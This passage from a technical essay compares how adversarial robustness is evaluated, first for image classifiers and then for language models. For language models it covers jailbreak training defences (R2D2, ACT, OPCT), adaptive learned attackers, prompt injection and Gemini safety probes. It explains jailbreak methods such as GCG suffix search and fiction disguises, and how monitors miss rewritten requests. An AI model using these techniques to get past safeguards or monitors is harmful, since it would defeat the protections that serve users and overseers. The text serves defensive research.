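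ME-Net deletes a random selection of pixels, fills the gaps with an estimate, and classifies the result. The estimation step has no usable gradient, so the developers' attack computed gradients as if deleting and filling pixels left the image unchanged. This approximation is reasonable, but each gradient depended on one random selection of pixels, and the model would draw a different selection at the next step. The adversarially trained version kept 50% accuracy under this attack. Averaging the gradient over 40 random selections reduced accuracy to 32%.

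The same network design gets over 40% with adversarial training alone, so ME-Net seems to have made the model less robust. This is probably because its developers also used the weak attack during training. An addition that weakens the tester's attack will usually weaken the training attack too, so the model trains on poor examples. This is a good reason to be suspicious when adding a new component to adversarial training raises the score.

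An adaptive attack still gives only an upper bound on robustness, so a stronger attack could lower ME-Net's 32% further. There is also no general procedure for designing these attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used mostly familiar tools, but no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

### What AutoAttack and RobustBench standardise

If every test needs an expert, most published figures will be poor. AutoAttack was designed to provide most of the benefit of expert testing without an expert. Croce and Hein fixed all its settings in advance so that a developer can't choose a weak attack, deliberately or by accident. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its loss function, and changed both.

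Their version of PGD starts with steps of 2ε and halves them whenever progress stalls, restarting from the best point found so far. The loss function takes more explaining. Say a network gives three labels the scores 5, 3 and 1, with the first one correct. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change any of the network's decisions. But the usual loss turns scores into probabilities, and the wrong labels now have a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero as well, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative is a ratio:

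loss = −(score of correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

This gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and the multiplication doesn't change the result. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under the improved PGD attack was 79.7% when the attack used the usual loss and 41.2% when it used a version of this ratio.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) discusses another problem with the usual loss, which is that a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong. Suppose one change to an input gives the correct label a probability of 45% and two wrong labels 27.5% each. The loss is 0.80, but the model is still right. Another change gives the correct label 49% and a single wrong label 51%. The model is now wrong, though the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximises the loss will select the first change, which doesn't fool the model. AutoAttack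 reduces this problem by targeting wrong labels one at a time.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in order. The first is the improved PGD with the usual loss, and the second is the same PGD with the ratio loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn. The third looks for the smallest successful change, also aimed at nine labels. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on images that withstood the earlier ones. A CIFAR-10 image that withstands all four has been through 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 random trials.

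Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. It gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one, by more than ten points in 13 cases. It also changed the ranking, so anyone choosing a method from the published figures would have picked a worse one. Five networks trained with newer variants of adversarial training had reported accuracies between 57% and 69% on CIFAR-10, well above the 47% listed for Mądry and colleagues' network. Under AutoAttack, those five scored between 27% and 37%, while Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44%.

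RobustBench adds a common ε, the same test images, and evaluations by people other than the developers. It excludes networks whose gradients are mostly zero, along with the random and optimising defences mentioned earlier. These rules matter because small differences in testing can change a model's figure by about as much as the gap between leading entries. For instance, Wang used a shortened AutoAttack, with 40 steps instead of 100 and a quarter of the test images. The resulting figures were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Wang tested the rival models in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the figures aren't directly comparable with official ones.

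### What they miss

AutoAttack is still RobustBench's standard test, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). But Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and a defence can pass it without being robust.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. The defence they studied doubles the number of labels, so that "cat" has a partner, "dummy cat". The network is trained to label clean cats "cat" and attacked cats "dummy cat", and a final step turns "dummy cat" back into "cat". A standard attack is designed to raise some other label's score above the score for "cat". Training has made "dummy cat" the easiest label to raise. When its score passes the score for "cat", the attack has reached its goal, but the final answer is still correct.

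DAWA lowers the scores for both "cat" and "dummy cat", with more weight on whichever is higher. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.6% under AutoAttack and 29.5% under DAWA. AutoAttack overestimated the network's robustness because it optimized the wrong objective, not because the network masked its gradients in the usual sense.

RobustBench has two safeguards against such failures. One is a column for the lowest accuracy found with any attack. In the CIFAR-100 table, a MeanSparse model scores 44.78% under AutoAttack, which would rank it first, but 42.25% under an attack adapted to it, which ranks it second. The other safeguard is an automatic warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since an attack that doesn't use gradients should reduce accuracy little further.

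Croce and colleagues added the warning because of a k-Winners-Take-All network, a different network from the one that fell to 0.16%. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.5%, with Square Attack accounting for more than ten points of the drop. Running Square Attack thirty times instead of once lowered the figure to 7.4%. AutoAttack had therefore overestimated the network's robustness by eleven points, but it had still shown that the defence was much weaker than reported.

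*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that AutoAttack's changes at ε = 8 are so easy to detect that they would rarely succeed in practice, and that results on small images don't carry over directly to larger ones. The objection about image size seems right, but the one about detection is weaker because AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues studied one detector that caught 71% of standard attacks, but none when they designed the changes to look normal to the detector.

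A single percentage also doesn't show which inputs fail. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied a lot between classes and was particularly low for "deer" in networks trained against per-pixel changes. The figure covers only the listed perturbation set, so robustness to a sticker or a rotation has to be measured separately.

### Proofs that limit accuracy from below

A certified bound comes from proving, one input at a time, that no change in *S* alters the model's answer. If C is the share of inputs with such a proof, then

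C ≤ R ≤ A(a)

A critic can show that a model is less than 50% robust with an attack that brings its accuracy below 50%, but a developer who wants to guarantee at least 50% needs a proof, because however many attacks have failed, an untried one might succeed.

C can be far too low. For example, suppose two internal units in a network both copy an input value between 0 and 1, and the margin is 0.5 plus the first unit minus the second. The units always cancel, so the margin is always 0.5 and the model is always right. But interval bound propagation, the layer-by-layer method described earlier, tracks only the range of each unit, which is 0 to 1. Its bounds therefore include the impossible case where the first unit is 0 and the second is 1, which gives a margin of −0.5 and no proof. In a deep network, this kind of error builds up over many layers.

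Developers can reduce the slack by training the network so that its robustness is easier to prove. One such network on RobustBench has a proven accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true worst-case accuracy on those test images is therefore known to within 0.4 points, whatever attacks are developed later. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, about half that of the leading models. The tradeoff is much better on MNIST, where Croce and Hein list a network with 98.4% clean accuracy, 93.32% proven accuracy and 93.96% accuracy under attack.

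Certification can determine how robust a network is when the network is small or designed for certification and the lower and upper bounds on its robust accuracy nearly meet. For the leading CIFAR-10 model, the evidence for robustness is still that attacks have failed. Carlini and colleagues add that even a proof covers only the inputs someone has checked and doesn't extend to new ones.

A proof also makes the training method irrelevant. In the two-feature example, the formula for the worst-case margin certifies the model with weights (7, −1), although it came from fixed-set training. Without a proof, the training method affects how much a good score is worth. A low score in any valid test counts against the model, however it was trained. This table gives what a *high* score permits one to conclude:

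| Test | After fixed-set training | After in-loop training |
|---|---|---|
| Stored examples made on an older model | The model handles this attack's old outputs. Its accuracy under a fresh attack could still be zero. | The model resists examples transferred from that older model. Its white-box accuracy may be far lower. |
| The training attack, rerun on the finished model | The benefit extends beyond the stored examples to new ones from this attack. A better search may still succeed. | What the model learned on its training images carries over to new images. The attack may have become weak during training. |
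| Different strong attacks, such as AutoAttack | The model may really be robust in this perturbation set. That would be surprising enough to justify an adaptive attack. | For plain multi-step PGD training, the figure is probably close to the worst case. With added components, it may be much too high. |
| A serious adaptive attack | The model is probably robust in this perturbation set, despite the way it was trained. A better attack could still lower the figure. | The model is probably robust in this perturbation set, including any added components that the attack targeted. A better attack could still lower the figure. |

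## Language models: stored jailbreaks and attacks run during training

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to help with something it would normally refuse, often by disguising the request as fiction or research. As with images, developers can train on a stored collection of jailbreaks or run an attack against the current model during training. But attacks on text are slower than attacks on images, and their success is harder to define.

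### What makes text different

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but language models process text as tokens (words or parts of words), which can only be swapped whole. Trying every string of tokens is impossible, since 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 10⁹⁰ strings. The attacker can use the gradient to find swaps that might help, but because each swap is a jump instead of a small step, the attack has to run the model on many candidates to see which ones work. GCG, a widely used attack, adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping them to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) needed 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to produce one GCG prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters.

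Language models also have no agreed perturbation set. An attacker who changes an image has to keep it close to the original, but a person who wants harmful instructions can type anything. According to Mazeika and colleagues, adversarial training makes an image classifier's answers stable around each input, whereas it restricts what a language model may output. If a developer claims that no prompt will get a certain kind of help from the model, any jailbreak that gets it refutes the claim. But if the claim covers only role-playing prompts, for example, people can disagree about which prompts count.

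Testing a language model also requires deciding whether each answer was harmful. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge this, and it agreed with human labels on 93.2% of test answers, compared with 88.4% for an earlier judge based on GPT-4 and 69.9% for a simple check for refusal phrases. A judge's false alarms can make a language model seem less robust than it is, whereas a valid attack on an image model can only overstate robustness. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers at random, an attacker with 40 attempts has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false success.

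### R2D2 and its pool of attack prompts

Mazeika and colleagues also introduced an early method for running a strong attack inside a language model's training loop, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). Since GCG is too slow to start afresh for every batch, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves a few of them at a time:

```
start with a pool of 180 attack prompts
repeat 500 times:
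    draw 8 prompts from the pool
    improve each with 5 GCG steps against the current model
    change the weights to make agreeing less likely
        and refusing more likely
    every 50 updates, restart 20% of the pool
```

The loss has two parts for each attack prompt. The first is −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model begins its response with the phrase of agreement that GCG optimizes for. This part is large when *p* is close to 1. The second is the usual loss for producing a fixed refusal sentence. Another term, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

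On average, a prompt waits about 22 updates between draws, so it is somewhat out of date when it is drawn again. The five GCG steps then adapt it to the current weights, which makes this in-loop training. Hingun and colleagues similarly started each road-sign attack from the previous patch. R2D2 draws 4,000 prompts during training. Generating them from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would take about a week on eight graphics processors, whereas the full training run took 16 hours on the same number.

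The table gives the percentage of attack prompts that succeeded against three models. Zephyr 7B has the same base model as R2D2, but Zephyr's developers didn't train it to avoid harmful answers. Meta trained Llama 2 7B Chat over several rounds in which people searched for attacks by hand.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (used to train R2D2) | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
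| AutoPrompt, a similar token search | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Stored jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves such jailbreaks | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP, which explores a tree of rewrites | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

Recomputing attacks during training kept R2D2's examples current, but all of them came from GCG. R2D2 was the most robust of the three models against GCG, but TAP succeeded on it about as often as on Zephyr. TAP succeeded less than a sixth as often on Llama 2. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train against several different attacks.

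The table also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from updating the attacks. Zephyr complied with about 65% of undisguised harmful requests and R2D2 with 14%, so part of the gain came from learning to refuse. Comparing R2D2 with a version trained to refuse a stored set of prompts would have separated the two effects. The closest comparison is a 2023 experiment in which Neel Jain and colleagues trained on a static set of harmful prompts. Mazeika and colleagues describe its results as negative, but it used a different setup.

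R2D2's resistance to token searches didn't last either. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports a 100% success rate against R2D2, with GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers wrote a prompt template, sometimes adapting it to the target, then used random search to find an ending that made a word of agreement more likely. GCG has much the same goal, so it probably failed against R2D2 because of where and how it searched, rather than because no prompt would work.

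### Attacking the numbers instead of the words

A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that later layers process. Developers can avoid the slow search over words by using PGD to change these numbers directly, as they would change an image's pixels, with a limit ε on the size of the change. A ten-step attack probably takes seconds instead of GCG's 20 minutes, which is fast enough to repeat for every batch.

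The inner maximisation then looks like the one for images:

max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(w, embedding(prompt) + δ, refusal)

A real attacker, however, has to type words. Suppose, for illustration, that the nearest other word to "film" is at a distance of 1. With ε at 0.3, no changed version of "film" corresponds to a real word. Training makes the model robust in a small region that contains no other words, and an attacker who replaces "film" with "novel" lands outside that region. With ε at 1.5, the region contains several real words but also a great many points that nobody can type. Training the model to withstand attacks at those points probably makes it somewhat less useful, even though the attacks can't happen.

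A model that refuses at every point in the larger region also refuses for every word inside it, so success there would carry over to real attacks. But most jailbreaks rewrite the whole request, and the new version may have a different length and share no words with the original, so no reasonable ε around the original prompt would cover it. Dyrmishi and colleagues saw a related problem when training on typing errors, which take little compute to generate, gave only part of the protection that training on synonyms did.

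Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations, which are the numbers passed between later layers. This may suit jailbreaks better, because a single change there might represent an idea such as "this is only a story", which an attacker could express in thousands of ways. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested such a change on a version of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, that they had trained to resist jailbreaks. The model refused about 96% of jailbreaks before they shifted its activations along a single direction, and only 1% afterward.

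An attacker who has the weights and runs the model can make that shift in the activations directly, but someone who can only send prompts would need to find words that cause it, and such words may not exist. A model can therefore fail against attacks on its activations and still resist every prompt anyone tries. A model that passes a test with a small ε may also fail against a prompt that moves the activations further than ε.

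### Training against a model that learns to attack

A second language model can write the attacks instead. It reads a harmful request and writes a disguised version, the defender answers, and a judge scores the answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker's more successful prompts more likely. The defender learns to refuse the disguised requests, and it also trains on harmless prompts so that it can't succeed by refusing everything. This is in-loop training if both models keep learning together. If developers train the defender against a finished attacker and then train a new attacker, the attacks arrive in rounds, as in the Go experiments. Ge and colleagues (2023) built an early version for language models that generated new attack prompts four times during training.

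A learned attacker writes ordinary sentences, so its prompts resemble what people type much more than GCG's strings or changed embeddings do, but training it takes a lot of computation. In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues left such attackers out of their comparison because fine-tuning one for every harmful behaviour exceeded their budget. In a 2026 study with smaller models, training one attacker took about five hours on a single graphics processor, while the simplest defence took about six minutes. Training a new attacker after every update is therefore impractical, so the defender has to keep improving an existing one.

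The attacker's training can also stop too early. Later attackers in *GPT-Red* and the Go experiments could break older versions of the defender too, so a defender that resists its current attacker may have weaknesses that a longer-trained attacker would find.

### Stored jailbreaks that held up against a new attacker

Shah and colleagues trained on stored jailbreaks alone, then tested the result with a learned attacker. They paired each harmful request with a disguised version of it. A safety-trained model usually refuses the plain request, so their method, activation consistency training (ACT), tries to make the model process the disguised request as if it were the plain one.

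The two prompts share no wording, but both finish with about six formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. ACT compares the activations at those tokens. Write *v* for the original weights, *w* for the weights in training, and *h* for the activations:

loss = sum over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(w, disguised) − h(v, plain)‖²

The loss is zero when the disguise doesn't change the activations at those tokens. ACT doesn't search for harmful changes to the activations, so it isn't latent adversarial training. Shah and colleagues compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains the model to answer the disguised request with the original model's response to the plain one.

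For each model, Shah and colleagues collected about 100 pairs before training. They took the jailbreaks from a public dataset or had another language model write them, and chose ones that worked on the undefended model. ACT then trained the model on these same pairs up to 70 times, along with some harmless prompts. This is fixed-set training in the sense used for images.

The next table shows how often attacks succeeded against each model. The stored-jailbreak results use held-out jailbreaks, with one attempt per request. For the adaptive columns, Shah and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each version of each model and counted the attack on a request as successful if any of 40 attempts worked.

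| Model | Stored: no defence | Stored: BCT | Stored: ACT | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: BCT | Adaptive: ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 51.0% | 2.4% | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 88% | 57% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 97% | 15% | 0% |

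Testing a model on stored jailbreaks can understate its vulnerability. The undefended GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, complied with only 12.2% of the stored jailbreaks but with 94% of requests from an attacker trained against it. After ACT, the attacker succeeded on 1%.

Fixed-set training does not always fail under a fresh attack. In these results, a new attacker trained against the finished model made almost no progress on three of the five models. BCT did just as well as ACT on GPT-OSS-20B, so the success isn't specific to ACT.

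A likely reason is that the language models already refused the plain requests, so training only had to connect the disguised versions to that refusal. Thakur and colleagues' image classifiers had to learn from the stored examples which features to rely on, and could instead learn patterns specific to one attack. Shah and colleagues' experiment with a single direction fits this account. Adding the shift to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse every jailbreak in the test, so one simple change reproduced much of what ACT had taught that model. But at that strength the shifted model also refused 21% of harmless prompts.

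A model that refused too broadly would also look robust in the table, so performance on harmless questions matters too. GPT-OSS-20B's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 83.1% to 75.2% after ACT. Exam questions rarely sound dangerous, so MMLU doesn't measure how often the defended models refuse harmless questions about topics like poisons or locks.

### How hard the attacker tried

The attacker in these tests was a language model with 7 billion parameters. It first made about 1,800 practice attempts on 15 harmful requests. In the test, it had eight sessions of five attempts for each request, and could read the target's replies and scores between attempts. It had no access to the target's gradients, and Shah and colleagues say that an attacker with that access might get past the defence.

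The attacker's starting point also favoured the defence. Each session began with three example jailbreaks from the same family as the defender's training data, mostly role-play and invented scenarios. The attacker could move away from them only if something else began to work. Its training method compares eight sessions on the same request and reinforces the better ones. If the defender refuses everything in all eight, the scores are nearly equal and the attacker has almost nothing to learn from, even if a very different kind of prompt would succeed. Practising on a weaker defender first might help, much as some of Tseng and colleagues' Go attackers started from earlier attackers.

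Two results suggest that the adaptive attacker missed prompts that were already available. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, the stored jailbreaks worked on 51% of requests with one attempt each, while the adaptive attacker succeeded on 36% with forty attempts each. Against GPT-OSS-20B with ACT, the figures were 4.5% and 1%. The second difference could easily be chance, and the two sets of requests may not match exactly. But a real attacker would also try the known jailbreaks, so the success rate under the worst attack for each request should be at least as high as the rate for the stored jailbreaks.

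An attacker can do much better on requests it has practised on. Against Phi-4-reasoning with BCT, the attacker succeeded on 67% of the 15 requests it had practised on but only 6% of the other 85. Most people who attack a model want an answer to one specific request and can practise on it. Against the same model with ACT, the attacker had no successes in either group.

None of the attacker's 3,400 attempts on unseen requests worked against Qwen3-8B with ACT. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance could still be as high as about 0.09%, using the usual 95% limit. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts at one request would succeed almost 60% of the time.

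Shah and colleagues' own tests of prompt injection give a reason to take these limits seriously. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model is processing for someone else, such as a document. Shah and colleagues trained ACT on 500 stored injections and tested it with another learned attacker, which had a smaller language model but far more practice:

| | Jailbreaks | Prompt injections |
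|---|---|---|
| Attacker's practice attempts | About 1,800 | About 19,200 |
| Attacker's starting examples | Same family as the training data | 16 patterns written by hand |
| Attempts per test item | 40 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B with ACT, stored attacks | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with ACT, adaptive attacker | 0% | 59.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with ACT, stored attacks | 4.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with ACT, adaptive attacker | 1% | 37.0% |

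On Qwen3-8B, ACT appeared to have nearly solved the problem when tested with stored injections, but the adaptive attacker hijacked the model on more than half of the test items. The same stored injections succeeded against Gemma-4-E4B 2% of the time, while adaptive ones succeeded at least 96% of the time. Image models show a similar gap between stored and adaptive attacks. The injection and jailbreak tasks differ in many ways, so the injection attacker's extra attempts may not explain its success. A fair test would give the jailbreak attacker 19,200 attempts and more varied starting examples.

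### New answers to old attacks

In a stored training example for a language model, both the attack prompt and the answer can go out of date. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, kept the prompts fixed and refreshed only the answers. Their study and Shah and colleagues' study both appeared in May 2026, share two researchers and use almost the same attacker, so they aren't independent.

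In on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the current model answers a stored jailbreak. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the plain request instead and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. The penalty for a token is

log(probability under the current model) − log(probability under the teacher)

Suppose the current model begins with "Sure", which it gives a probability of 80% and the teacher gives 0.1%. The penalty is log(800), or about 6.7, so training makes "Sure" much less likely. If the current model begins with a refusal that it gives 10% and the teacher gives 90%, the penalty is about −2.2, so training makes the refusal more likely. BCT instead trains on refusals written in advance and never corrects the model's own attempts.

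The four methods therefore refresh different things:

| Method | Attack prompts | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | Stored | Stored answers to the plain requests |
| ACT | Stored | Stored activations for the plain requests |
| OPCT | Stored | Its own new answers, scored by a frozen teacher |
| R2D2 | Updated against the current model | A fixed refusal sentence |

These are the success rates of the adaptive attacker on 83 unseen requests:

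| Model | No defence | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

According to the settings Han and colleagues list, this attacker had about 18,000 practice attempts, ten times as many as Shah and colleagues' jailbreak attacker, which makes the low figures more convincing. But its starting examples came from jailbreaks for the same requests the defenders had trained on, and it had no access to gradients either.

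Han and colleagues conclude that training on the model's own answers helps it generalise. The results on the two Qwen models support this, but OPCT also involved far more training than BCT. Under OPCT, Qwen3-4B generated eight answers to each of about 100 prompts in each of 18 passes, about 14,400 in total, while BCT trained five times on one stored answer per prompt. Generating new answers can't be essential, because ACT reached 0% on Qwen3-8B without training on answers.

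The methods also harmed the models' other abilities to different degrees. BCT gave GPT-OSS-20B a perfect defence but cut its score on a set of mathematics problems from 90.6% to 6.8%, while OPCT kept the score at 88.4%. On Qwen3-8B, however, OPCT lowered the score from 80.8% to 59.2%, which is too large a drop to call minimal degradation. In Shah and colleagues' tests, BCT lowered GPT-OSS-20B's MMLU score by less than three points, so the settings may matter as much as the method.

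It is safer to compare methods within one study than across the two, because the studies used different judges, different thresholds for harm and partly different prompts. Stored jailbreaks succeeded against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B 12.2% of the time in one study and 36.2% in the other. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was higher in the first study, at 62.6% compared with 37.8% in the second.

### Published defences and what developers do about them

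*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including some based on special prompts, some on training and some on filters. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

ACT and OPCT came out later and weren't among the 12. Both have been tested against an attacker trained to break them, which is stronger evidence than a test on stored prompts alone. But their developers ran those tests, with one kind of attacker and a modest budget. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen image defences, most of which had also been tested with adaptive attacks by their developers. The 1% figure for GPT-OSS-20B would probably rise under an attack as strong as those of Nasr and colleagues.

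Stopping after one attempt can also hide a weakness. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another over several rounds, changing its approach after each reply. When they counted only the first attempt, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. A stored set of prompts usually tests little more than that first attempt.

Some developers no longer rely on refusal training alone. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write that current methods for training models to reject harmful requests aren't robust enough. Their team at Google DeepMind therefore built monitors that check requests for signs of cyberattacks. The kind that needs the least compute is a probe, a small classifier that takes the main model's activations as input, and Google has deployed such probes with Gemini. A probe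 can pass uncertain cases to a language model for a second check, which takes far less compute than sending it every request.

A monitor can also go out of date. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on a fixed collection of labelled prompts and used jailbreaks only for testing. The probe they selected for further study missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with publicly known jailbreaks and 42.5% of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, missed 8.7% and 20.7% respectively. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

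Adding newly found jailbreaks to the training data should still help against people who copy them, just as a stored set helps against a universal pattern that many attackers share. To defend against attackers who write their own, the developer has to run new attacks on the updated model and its monitors together. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, so a more cautious threshold would catch more of the rewritten requests but block more harmless ones.
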